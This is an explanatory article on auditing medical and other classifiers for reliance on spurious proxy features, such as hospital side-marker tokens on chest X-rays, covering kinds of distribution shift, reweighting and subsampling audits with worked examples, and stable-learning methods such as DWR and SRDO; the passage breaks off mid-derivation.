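# Testing whether deployed classifiers rely on spurious proxy features under distribution shift

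## What it means for a classifier to rest on a proxy feature

A classifier is a model that assigns labels to inputs, for example "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. Developers train it on labelled examples, and training favours any pattern that helps predict the label in those examples, including patterns that have nothing to do with what the label means. A classifier that relies on such patterns can do well in tests on data from the same source and fail elsewhere. Audits for spurious proxy features aim to find this reliance before it causes a failure. They borrow many of their methods from research on out-of-distribution generalisation, which studies how models perform on data unlike their training data.

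A well-known example of a proxy feature is the metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray's field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. These tokens often differ between hospitals, so they can reveal where an X-ray was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia label, against about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A network that used only the token would therefore still make useful guesses on a mixture of the two.

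The token is a proxy feature, meaning that it predicts the label because it accompanies signs of disease but is not itself one of them. Opacity in the lung is a core feature, one whose relation to the label developers want the classifier to learn. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), groups examples by their combination of label and proxy, so two hospitals and two labels give four groups. A classifier that relies on the token will tend to do worst where the token predicts the wrong label, as on NIH films that show pneumonia. Its accuracy in the group where it does worst is called its worst-group accuracy. If that group is small, average accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is low.

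"Spurious" has several meanings. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it arises by chance or through a third variable, with no causal link between the two things. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found few who relied on a causal definition. The researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it generalised to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether its use did harm. A correlation can be spurious by one definition and not by another. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so a statistician would call the correlation between them spurious, but it is stable and a forecaster could use it.

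Generalisation is the standard that counts in an audit under distribution shift. A spurious association is one that holds in the training data and can break in deployment, so calling an association spurious requires having some deployment in mind. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so tubes often appear on films with that label. A classifier that detects tubes might generalise well across hospitals with the same practice, but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

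### Encoding, reliance and spuriousness

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on the token has to answer three separate questions, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The first is whether the token is encoded, meaning that someone can recover it from the model's internal representation. The second is whether the model relies on it, meaning that changing the token while keeping the rest of the film fixed changes the output. The third is whether that reliance is spurious.

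A neural network can encode which hospital a film came from without relying on it. The network's layers turn the film into a vector of numbers, h, in the penultimate layer, and the last layer multiplies h by a vector of weights w to get a score, w·h. Suppose that swapping one hospital's token for another's changes h by a vector d. The score then changes by w·d. To test for encoding, an auditor trains a probe, a small second classifier that predicts the hospital from h with its own weights v. The probe can succeed if v·d is large enough, even when w is perpendicular to d and the swap leaves the score unchanged.

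Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, illustrate the difference between encoding an attribute and using it with the example of data points that differ in colour and shape. Classifying colour and classifying shape may require the same two features, weighted differently. The colour classifier's features are then enough to predict shape, even though shape plays no part in the colour decision. Experiments on chest X-ray models support this distinction, including those by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

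Evidence that part of a model attends to the proxy has a similar limit. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) located an attention head (a component that weighs different parts of the image) that focuses on text in the corner of chest X-rays. When they disabled it, diagnoses changed no more on X-rays where the head had focused on the corner than on other X-rays. They conclude that other components carry the same signal, but the result is equally consistent with a classifier whose output never used the signal.

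Testing whether a classifier relies on a feature requires changing the feature itself. Let f(l, m) be the classifier, where m is the token and l is everything else on the film. The classifier relies on the token if replacing m with another token m′ changes the output, so that f(l, m) ≠ f(l, m′). In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested COVID-19 models this way by swapping the side markers of positive and negative films. As a control, they also swapped random patches of the same size, since any edit may disturb a network somewhat. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found such an effect when they covered the text with a flat grey patch and the attention head focused on the patch itself, so they also tried filling the area with texture from the surrounding tissue.

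Swapping a feature also tests only whether the classifier relies on that feature. In the films that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital, probably because of differences in equipment and image processing. A classifier could pass a test with swapped tokens and still use these other differences to identify the hospital and base its predictions on it.

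A feature that a classifier relies on is not necessarily spurious. A good classifier relies on lung opacity, and its users want it to. Features that are only partly legitimate are harder to judge, and age is the usual example. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, point out that the risk of many diseases changes with age, so a model that ignored age could lose accuracy. But the training data may also exaggerate the relation. Suppose that a hospital admits old people only when they are very ill. A classifier trained there will learn a stronger association between age and disease than exists in the population, and will raise too many alarms about healthy old people elsewhere. The part of the association that reflects biology will probably hold elsewhere, but the part that reflects admissions may not. A test that changes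 the patient's apparent age and records how the output changes measures the combined effect of both parts.

Brown and colleagues deal with this by redefining shortcut learning as any effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user decides what "considerably" means. This makes the test practical for age, but it replaces a claim about causes with a judgement about which trade-offs are acceptable.

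### Kinds of shift, confounders and overlap

Whether an association breaks depends on what changes between training and deployment. Let X be the film, including the token, and Y the label, and write P for their distribution in training and Q for their distribution in deployment. Three kinds of shift matter most:

- Covariate shift: Q(X) ≠ P(X), while Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). Mount Sinai sends a larger share of the films than before, and films that look alike carry the same risk as ever.
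- Label shift: Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), while Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y). An outbreak multiplies the odds of pneumonia by the same factor at both hospitals, and the films of the sick and of the healthy each look as they did.
- Conditional shift: Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X). Mount Sinai starts to X-ray many healthy outpatients, and a film with its token now carries a lower risk than the same film did in training.

Conditional shift is also called concept shift or Y|X-shift, though usage varies somewhat. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) reserves "concept shift" for cases where P(X) stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists conditional and concept shift as separate categories.

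Bayes' rule shows which of these shifts makes the token dangerous. Split the film into lung signs L and token M, and assume that pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals. Then

P(Y=1|L,M) / P(Y=0|L,M) = [P(L|Y=1) / P(L|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1|M) / P(Y=0|M)].

The left side is the odds of pneumonia given the whole film. The first factor on the right is the evidence from the lungs, and the second is the odds of pneumonia at the hospital that the token identifies. Given the shares of positive films that Zech and colleagues report, the second factor is more than forty times as large for Mount Sinai as for the NIH, so the best possible classifier on the training distribution uses the token.

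Under pure covariate shift, both factors keep their values and using the token remains correct. Label shift changes P(Y|X), but it multiplies the odds by the same factor for every film, so a developer who knows the new rate of disease can correct for it. Relying on the token becomes a problem when the second factor changes for one hospital and not for the other. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the relation between the label and some of the features shifts, while the distribution of the other features, given the label and those shifting features, stays the same. In the X-ray case, the token is the feature whose relation to the label shifts. An audit that only reweights inputs can imitate a covariate shift, but it needs further assumptions to predict how P(Y|X) will change at the next hospital.

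The kind of shift to expect depends partly on how the label was produced. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish causal prediction, from cause to effect, from anticausal prediction, from effect to cause. Their test is to ask whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. A laboratory result would not change, so the disease causes the image and prediction is anticausal. A change in how common the disease is then tends to appear as label shift. A label taken from a radiologist's report could change, though the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. With labels of this kind, labelling habits directly affect P(Y|X). Zech and colleagues say that their method for extracting labels from reports marked films as positive more liberally at Mount Sinai than at the other sites, so some of the gap in pneumonia rates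 may come from the labelling rather than the patients.

The token and the label are associated because of a confounder, a variable that influences both. Here the confounder is the hospital, which determines the token and, through its patients and labelling, the share of positive films. An auditor can compare films within each hospital if the hospital is recorded, but can't make this kind of comparison when a confounder is unobserved. For example, Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues noticed the visible differences between the films only when they went through them by hand. Confounding can also affect the audit. If sicker patients end up at one hospital and their pneumonia is easier to see, error rates will differ between the token groups even for a classifier that never uses the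 token. Methods that adjust for recorded variables assume that no confounding remains after adjustment, an assumption that Abdelsamea and colleagues discuss as ignorability.

Adjustment also needs overlap, which means that every combination of feature values that matters must occur in the data with positive probability. For the token, the weaker condition is that P(Y=y, M=m) > 0 in all four groups, and the stricter one is that both tokens occur among films with similar lungs. DeGrave and colleagues describe COVID-19 datasets that violate even the weaker condition, because all the positive films came from one source and all the negative films from another. Weighting cannot fix this, because the missing groups contain no films to weight. The same problem arises between datasets when a new hospital has a token that never occurred in training. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate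 and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that the usual definition of a Y|X-shift fails where the two input distributions do not cover the same inputs, because there is no training value of P(Y|X) to compare with.

### What the auditor has access to

The tests an auditor can run depend on what the auditor has access to. An auditor who has only the classifier's predictions on a set of films, and the films' labels and tokens, can compare errors between groups and can weight or resample the films so that token and disease are no longer associated. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets in this way to balance age, race and disease rates. An auditor who can also get predictions on new films can make swaps like those DeGrave and colleagues made. A lack of labels often limits testing. Castro and colleagues point out that data from deployment arrive without confirmed diagnoses, so auditors usually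 have to simulate the shift on data they already have.

An auditor with access to a model's internal representations can also probe them or remove information from them. Kim and colleagues subtract the part of a representation that a linear regression on a patient attribute can predict, train a new classifier on the remainder, and measure how far performance drops. They call the result associational, since the removed part may also carry imaging features that are merely correlated with the attribute. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) implemented twenty methods of this sort in *SHORTKIT-ML* and benchmarked the thirteen that need only embeddings (the vectors h), labels and attributes. The other seven need gradients, activations from intermediate layers, examples of a concept or the training of auxiliary models. Their framework counts it as a sign of a shortcut if the embeddings still carry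 information about the attribute once the label is known. This criterion tests whether the attribute is encoded, and an auditor needs further evidence to establish that the classifier relies on it.

An auditor who has the training data and can retrain the model can change the association itself and see how the resulting model differs. Zech and colleagues built five training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between two hospitals. Brown and colleagues trained many models that encoded age more or less strongly, and checked whether fairness varied with the strength of the encoding.

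Retraining changes what an audit tests. Swapping tokens on a finished classifier tests that one frozen model, which may be the one a hospital is running. Experiments with retrained models test the training recipe, meaning the data, architecture and training procedure together. They can show that the recipe tends to produce models that use the token when it is informative, but the particular model in service may differ from others trained the same way. Similarly, a clean result for a frozen model does not carry over to a version retrained on new data. The method of Kim and colleagues falls in between, since it trains a new classifier on top of a frozen representation.

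### Where the methods came from

The reweighting methods grew out of older work in statistics and causal inference. In statistics, Shimodaira (2000) studied models fitted on inputs from one distribution and used on inputs from another, and proposed weighting each training case by how much more common its input is in the second distribution than in the first. This method, called importance weighting, assumes covariate shift.

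Covariate balancing comes from causal inference. When researchers compare treated and untreated patients outside a randomised trial, they weight the patients so that the two groups match in age, severity of illness and other recorded characteristics. Differences in these characteristics then no longer distort the comparison of outcomes.

From 2018 on, work on "stable learning" combined the two for prediction. The method treats each input feature in turn as the treatment and finds a single set of weights that makes the features approximately independent, in the hope that a model trained on the weighted data will perform well in unsampled environments. An auditor can apply the same weights to the test cases of a finished classifier, or retrain the classifier with them and compare the result with the original.

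## Reweighting test cases to check a fixed classifier

The simplest audit of a finished classifier needs three things for each test case: the classifier's prediction, the true label Y, and a recorded value of the suspected proxy, A. The auditor gives each case a weight that depends on its group:

w(a,y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a,y).

Here P(a,y) is the share of test cases with proxy value a and label y, and P(a) and P(y) are the overall shares of a and y. The numerator is the share of cases that would have both values if proxy and label were independent, so combinations more common than that get a weight below 1 and rarer ones get a weight above 1. In the weighted sample, the proxy no longer predicts the label, but the overall rate of disease stays the same. The auditor compares accuracy with and without the weights.

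*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) uses these weights to train classifiers. It proves that the weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in a population where A and Y are independent. The result also applies to a classifier that has already been trained.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals, half of them with pneumonia. Let A be 1 for films with the first hospital's token and 0 for films with the second's. Token and disease agree on 900 films, of which 450 have A = 1 and pneumonia and 450 have A = 0 and no pneumonia. They conflict on the other 100, of which 50 have A = 1 and no pneumonia and 50 have A = 0 and pneumonia.

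Each group would hold 25 percent of the films if token and disease were independent. The weight is therefore 0.25/0.45 = 0.556 for an agreeing film and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for a conflicting one. After weighting, the 900 agreeing films count for 500 and the 100 conflicting films also count for 500. Three imaginary classifiers then score as follows:

| Classifier | Right on agreeing films | Right on conflicting films | Raw accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
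|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the token | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Equally good in every group | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Better where the token agrees | 97% | 60% | 93.3% | 78.5% |

The token-only classifier's accuracy falls to chance. The classifier in the last row has the highest raw accuracy of the three, but it drops below the second once the weights remove the association.

The size of the drop depends on the test set as well as the classifier. Conflicting films make up 10 percent of the raw sample and 50 percent of the weighted one, so the drop is 0.4 times the 37-point gap between the two groups' accuracies, or 14.8 points. If the token and the disease agreed on only 60 percent of the films, the same classifier would drop by 3.7 points. Drops from different test sets are therefore hard to compare unless the auditor also reports the accuracy in each group.

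### How much information the weights leave

Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few cases. The effective sample size measures the cost. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

For the classifier that is right 85 percent of the time in every group, the weighted accuracy is about as precise as an ordinary accuracy computed on 360 films. The weighted accuracy has a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for the raw accuracy.

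For the classifier in the last row, the figure of 360 is a little too optimistic, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 conflicting films. The classifier got 60 of them right, so the 95 percent interval for its accuracy on such films runs from about 50 to 69 percent. Its weighted accuracy is 78.5 percent, give or take 4.8 points. The interval for the drop runs from about 11 to 19 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

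In a test set with this symmetric layout, the effective sample size is 4nc(1−c), where n is the number of films and c is the share that conflict. If only 10 of the 1,000 films conflicted, the effective size would be about 40. Adding more agreeing films would hardly help, so an auditor with money to label more data should spend it on finding conflicting films.

A possible response is to use less extreme weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, show that weights which reproduce the target distribution exactly are usually not the best ones for training on limited data. They work out the best choice for a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their intercepts, b₁ and b₀. If a group makes up a share p_tr of the training data and p_te of the target population, training should give it a total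 weight of

p* = (p_te + η p_tr) / (1 + η), where η = σ²(d+1) / [n(b₁−b₀)² p_tr(1−p_tr)].

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of features and n the number of training cases. More noise or more features raise η and move the best weight towards the group's share in the training data, while more cases or a larger difference between the groups move it towards the group's share in the target. With 1,000 training cases, 89 features, σ² equal to (b₁−b₀)², and a group that makes up 10 percent of the training data and 50 percent of the target, η is 1 and the best total weight for the group is 30 percent.

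That derivation concerns training. Scoring a fixed classifier involves a similar trade-off between bias and variance, but bias matters more in an audit. If the auditor gave the conflicting films 30 percent of the total weight instead of 50, the last classifier would score 85.9 percent, with an interval of only 3 points either way. But the drop would shrink to 7.4 points, half its full size. Milder weights always move the result towards raw accuracy, and so towards finding no problem. An auditor looking for reliance therefore has good reason to keep the full weights and report the wider interval.

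### Worst-group accuracy and balanced subsampling

Weighted accuracy is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. The last classifier in the table is right on 60 of the 100 conflicting films. That could mean 30 of the 50 in each conflicting group, or 45 of the 50 healthy patients and only 15 of the 50 with pneumonia. Its weighted accuracy is 78.5 percent either way, but in the second case it misses 70 percent of the pneumonia patients whose films carry the second hospital's token. Worst-group accuracy shows the difference, since it is 60 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second.

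But worst-group accuracy can be low for reasons unrelated to the proxy. A classifier that is right on 95 percent of healthy patients and 75 percent of sick ones, regardless of the token, has a worst-group accuracy of 75 percent. Its raw and weighted accuracies are both 85 percent, because the weights leave the rate of disease unchanged. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy. If 30 of 50 films are classified correctly, the interval runs from 46 to 72 percent. The estimate also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. If a classifier's true accuracy were 85 percent in all four groups, its measured worst-group accuracy would be three to four points lower on average.

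Balanced subsampling discards films until all groups are the same size. In the example, this leaves 50 films per group, or 200 in total, and the expected accuracy is again 78.5 percent, with an interval of about 5 points either way. The result depends on which agreeing films the auditor keeps, but averaging over many random draws recovers the weighted accuracy. If the disease is rare, making all four groups equal also raises its rate in the test set, which can change some scores even when the classifier distinguishes sick from healthy as well as before.

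*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits classifiers trained on a widely used collection of fake and genuine news. The selected model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.99 to 0.81 when the test articles covered different topics from the training articles. Part of the fall came from a change in the share of positive articles and a decision threshold that no longer suited the test articles. The rest occurred because the model was worse at telling the classes apart, so attributing the whole fall to a shortcut would overstate the shortcut's effect.

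Subsampling is easier than weighting to extend to many recorded variables, because the auditor can look for similar patients instead of needing patients in every group. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues audited a hip-fracture classifier this way in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). They paired each of the 207 test films showing a fracture with a similar film without one, matching on more variables at each stage. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random film with a fracture above a random film without one. Unlike F1, AUC does not depend on how common fractures are.

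Badgeley and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.78 on the full test set of 5,970 films and 0.77 after random subsampling. Matching on age and sex left it at 0.76, so an audit limited to those two variables would have missed the larger drops that came with further matching. The AUC fell to 0.67 when they also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 (interval 0.46 to 0.58) when they added hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order.

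They conclude that the classifier predicted fractures through these variables. A fall to chance supports this better than a partial fall would, because a classifier that detected the fracture itself should still rank the matched films better than chance. The test does not identify which variable mattered most, and the fully matched set had only 411 films.

They repeated the audit on a fracture classifier built by another team in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That model first cropped each film to the hip joint and kept more detail, which may have removed cues at the edges of the image. However, the Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was also less demanding.

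### Two different invariance assumptions

Weighted accuracy describes a reweighted test set. To use it to forecast accuracy in deployment, the auditor has to assume that something stays the same between the test data and deployment. As before, let P be the distribution of the test data, Q the distribution in deployment, and X the film. Accuracy in deployment is the average of the group accuracies there, weighted by each group's share Q(a,y).

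Suppose first that the films within each group look the same in both places, so that

Q(X|A,Y) = P(X|A,Y).

A fixed classifier then has the same accuracy in each group as it had in the test, and only the shares of the groups change. The auditor can weight each case by Q(a,y)/P(a,y) if every group in deployment also occurs in the test set. The weights w(a,y) are the special case in which deployment keeps the overall shares of A and Y but removes the association between them.

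Importance weights on the inputs, Q(x)/P(x), need a different condition:

Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X).

Suppose the first hospital in the example starts to send 80 percent of the films instead of 50, and nothing else changes. This is covariate shift. Films with that hospital's token get a weight of 1.6 and the others a weight of 0.4. The token-only classifier is right on 90 percent of films from each hospital, so its reweighted accuracy is still 90 percent. That forecast is correct for this deployment, but it doesn't show what would happen if the token's association with the label changed.

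Weighting by w(a,y) simulates that break. It changes the odds of pneumonia at the first hospital from 9:1 to 1:1. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) then generally changes too, even though P(X|A,Y) stays the same.

P(Y|X) can also stay the same while the films within a group change. If a hospital starts to X-ray patients earlier in their illness, more of its pneumonia films will show only faint opacities, though a film with a given appearance may still carry the same risk. Accuracy on pneumonia films may then fall, and reweighting by A and Y will not predict the drop. The test set alone cannot establish whether P(Y|X) or the mix of films within each group will stay the same. With labelled films from the new hospital, one could check directly whether accuracy within each group has changed.

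The auditor also has to choose a realistic Q(a,y). In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) distinguish proxies that merely accompany a disease from patient characteristics that help cause it, such as body mass index. A high body mass index can lead to thickening of the heart's left ventricle, and it also affects the electrocardiogram that a classifier would use to diagnose the condition. The condition is more common in a heavier population, but its rate at any given body mass index stays the same.

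For such a variable, weights that make A and Y independent simulate a population that will never exist. Weights of Q(a)/P(a) fit better because they change how common high body mass is without changing its effect on the disease. Blaas and colleagues also show that under this kind of shift P(Y|X) is generally unstable but P(Y|X,A) is stable, so giving the classifier the patient's body mass index can make it more robust. In one of their simulations, 40 percent of patients in the training distribution had A = 1, and a classifier without access to A did worse than random guessing once the shift raised that share above 80 percent.

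### Why a drop in accuracy is not proof of reliance

Makar and colleagues show when a drop in accuracy after reweighting indicates that a classifier relies on the token. In their causal model, the disease affects the image only through a core signal, such as lung opacity, and the token affects the image separately. Among patients with the same label, the core signal has the same distribution whichever token the film has. For each label, a classifier that uses only the core signal is therefore equally accurate with either token, so reweighting cannot lower its accuracy except by chance. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption for text, that the shortcut is independent of the label-relevant content given the label.

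Differences in how sick the hospitals' patients are can break this assumption. Suppose the first hospital treats advanced pneumonia, and its patients without pneumonia often have scars or fluid in the lungs that resemble it. The second hospital sees early, faint pneumonia and many people with clear lungs. A classifier that uses only the lungs could then be right on 97 percent of the agreeing films and 60 percent of the conflicting films, the same figures as in the table, because the agreeing films are easier. Swapping the tokens would not change any of its predictions. If nobody has recorded severity, it is a hidden variable that produces the same drop in accuracy as reliance on the token would.

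Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use "presentation shift" to describe a disease that is equally common in two subgroups but looks different in them. They show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across subgroups. Of the shifts they analyse without selection bias, label shift is the only one where holding the label fixed equalises performance, provided the model does not receive subgroup membership as an input.

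The audit by Pfohl and colleagues lets the user choose whether to hold fixed the label, the inputs or the model's score. The auditor weights the whole population so that the chosen variable, V, has the same distribution as in one subgroup, then compares the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in that subgroup. A difference whose 95 percent interval excludes zero is evidence that V does not fully account for the performance gap. In American census data, differences in inputs explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can pass this test. Under covariate shift, for example, even an arbitrarily poor model passes if it ignores subgroup membership and the auditor controls for the inputs.

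A classifier can also rely on the proxy without a drop in accuracy. A token may shift the classifier's scores but move few of them across the decision threshold, so accuracy hardly changes. The conflicting films may also happen to be easier to diagnose for other reasons, which can hide the reliance.

An imbalance in the data, strong encoding of a proxy and a performance gap can occur together without clear evidence that one causes the other. Brown and colleagues studied a skin classifier that seemed an obvious case of using age as a shortcut for acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance varied with age by as much as 53 percent per decade. Yet across retrained models, fairness did not change systematically with the strength of the encoding (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). This is weak evidence that the model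 didn't use the shortcut, since they counted a correlation of −0.22 as a sign of shortcut learning in one of their chest X-ray experiments.

Makar and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays in which sex and disease were strongly associated, then tested them with and without the association. Even for the model trained to ignore sex, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.75 when the association was removed. Under their causal model, the AUC of a classifier that used only the core signal would not have fallen, so either some reliance on sex remained or the causal model did not quite fit the data. An auditor needs a test that changes the proxy itself, such as swapping the tokens, to decide between such explanations.

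### Empty groups and many candidate proxies

An empty group has no defined weight, since P(a,y) is zero, but this can go unnoticed if the software computes weights only for the groups that exist and averages over those. Suppose the 50 films with pneumonia and the second hospital's token were missing from the example. The other 950 films would still get weights, but those weights would add up to only 737. When every group has cases, the weights add up to the number of cases, so a shortfall shows that a group is missing. An auditor can then collect films for that group or limit the conclusion to the groups that were present.

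Empty groups are almost unavoidable when there are many candidate proxies. Twelve two-valued proxies and two labels define 8,192 groups, far more than the 1,000 films in the example. Testing the proxies one at a time avoids this problem but produces false alarms. If all twelve are harmless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5 percent level is 46 percent. Choosing the proxy with the largest drop and reporting that drop from the same films also tends to exaggerate it, so the auditor should confirm the drop on new films.

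Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, shorten the list of possible shortcuts before any weighting. They assume the data include auxiliary labels, which are recorded facts about each case, such as the camera type or the patient's age. They first drop any label that is unrelated to the disease once all the other auxiliary labels are known. Of the rest, they keep only those still related to the image once the disease and the other auxiliary labels are known. The second test would drop high sugar intake, for example, if it causes diabetic eye disease without otherwise changing how the retina looks, because the image would then contain no separate sign of it for a classifier to use.

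Tests of this kind have little power on raw images because images contain too many pixels. Zheng and Makar therefore train a model on part of the data to predict the auxiliary labels from the image, then run the test on the rest using the model's predictions instead of the image. They also set the significance level at 0.001, which would cut the chance of any false alarm among twelve harmless proxies to about 1 percent but make the test more likely to miss weaker associations.

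In the paper's simulations with bird photographs, the background and a camera artefact were the real shortcuts, and ten other labels affected the type of bird but not the picture. The method found the correct pair in all 10 simulations. The same tests on raw images found both shortcuts in 1 simulation and only one of the two in the other 9. However, the method selects proxies that a classifier could exploit in these data without using the classifier under audit, so the auditor still has to test whether that classifier relies on them.

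Simple group counts will not give usable weights if several proxies remain, or if one is continuous, such as age. For these cases, Zheng and Makar use permutation weighting. They copy the data, randomly shuffle the copy's labels to break any association with the proxies, and train a second classifier to tell shuffled cases from original ones. Each case's weight is the second classifier's estimate of the odds that the case comes from the shuffled copy. In the 1,000-film example, each conflicting group makes up 5 percent of the original data and about 25 percent of the shuffled copy, so the odds are 5 to 1, which gives the same weight as before.

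*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses permutation weighting because methods based on discrete groups often struggle when a group has few cases. It averages the weights over several shuffles to make them more stable. Permutation weighting still requires overlap, but only for the proxies that Zheng and Makar select. That is easier to satisfy than overlap for the whole list, though they acknowledge that it can fail in small samples.

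All of these methods work only if someone has recorded the proxy. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for unrecorded proxies in image classifiers. It maps which parts of each image contribute to the diagnosis and to the prediction of a sensitive attribute, then groups images with similar maps. The groups stayed much the same when the researchers retrained the auxiliary models used to make the maps, so they are repeatable candidates for an audit. However, a region can contribute to both predictions and still be a legitimate sign of disease. Stable learning does not require naming a proxy in advance, because it decorrelates all the inputs at once.

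## Theory: what decorrelating the inputs can prove

A tabular classifier can have dozens of input columns, any of which might be a proxy. Stable learning weights the rows so that all the input columns are independent of one another, then fits a linear regression to the weighted rows. A column that predicted the outcome only because it was correlated with other columns should then have a coefficient of zero. In the version the theory covers, the weights depend only on the inputs, so they change P(X) but not P(Y|X), unlike the group weights w(a,y).

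### Why an ordinary regression gives weight to a proxy

Suppose a table holds two test results for each patient, A and B. Each is either +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. A clerk also sets a flag V to +1 if the two results match and to −1 if they differ, and gets it right for 80 percent of patients, whatever the results. The chance of disease is

0.5 + 0.2A + 0.2AB.

Someone who knows A and B learns nothing more from V. Yet a linear regression of disease on A, B and V gives, even with unlimited data,

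0.5 + 0.2A + 0.12V.

The regression has no term for the product AB, and V is the best available substitute. If the regression had an AB term, V would add nothing. Suppose another hospital's clerks use the flag the other way round, so that it is right for only 20 percent of patients. This is a covariate shift, because the relation between the inputs and the disease is unchanged. The model's mean squared distance from the true risk rises from 0.026 to 0.083, while that of a model with only the 0.2A term would be 0.040 in both hospitals.

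*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) analyses the general case. It divides the inputs into stable features S, which affect the outcome in the same way everywhere, and unstable features V, which don't affect it but may correlate with S. The outcome is a linear function of S plus a remainder g(S) that the linear model omits. Least squares gives V a non-zero coefficient when V correlates with g(S), and if V also correlates with S, the coefficients of S are wrong too. If all the inputs were independent with mean zero, V's coefficient would correctly be zero even though the model omits g(S).

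Correlated inputs also magnify small errors in the form of the model. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, show that if a linear model misses the truth by at most δ at any point, the resulting error in its slopes is at most δ/γ, where γ² is the variance of the inputs in the direction where they vary least. For two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.99, γ is 0.1 and the error can reach 10δ, however many rows the table has. If the two inputs are uncorrelated, the limit is δ.

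### How DWR and SRDO find the weights

Kuang and colleagues call their algorithm Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR). In outline, it has four steps:

1. Give every row i a weight W_i, starting at 1.
2. For every pair of columns j and k, compute the weighted covariance (1/n)Σ W_i X_ij X_ik − [(1/n)Σ W_i X_ij] × [(1/n)Σ W_i X_ik].
3. Square these covariances, add them up, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the total smaller.
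4. Fit a weighted least squares regression, which chooses the coefficients β that minimise Σ W_i (Y_i − X_i β)².

The weights can't be negative, their average has to stay close to 1, and the average of their squares has to stay below a limit. When the average weight is 1, the effective sample size is n divided by the average squared weight, so the limit on the squares guarantees a minimum effective sample size.

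In the original algorithm, steps 3 and 4 alternate and share one objective, so the weights also depend on the regression's errors and therefore on the label. Auditors should finish learning the weights before they start the regression. Otherwise the weighting may change P(Y|X), and the theorems below no longer apply.

Twelve columns form only 66 pairs, so DWR has far fewer conditions to satisfy than a method that needs cases in each of thousands of groups. But zero covariance between every pair is weaker than independence. In the example with the flag, neither A nor B alone carries any information about V, so all the covariances are zero from the start. DWR therefore leaves every weight at 1, and V keeps its coefficient of 0.12. Kuang and colleagues note that an analyst can add polynomial terms to the columns. A column for AB would solve the problem here, but the auditor would have to think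 of adding it.

The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO), from Shen and colleagues, aims at full independence:

1. Build a second table with the same columns, filling each cell with a value drawn at random from the same column of the original. The columns of this table are independent.
2. Train a classifier to tell rows of the second table (Z = 1) from rows of the original (Z = 0).
3. Weight each original row x by the odds P(Z=1|x)/P(Z=0|x), then divide by the average weight.

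By Bayes' rule, these odds are proportional to the ratio

P(X₁)P(X₂)…P(X_p) / P(X₁,X₂,…,X_p),

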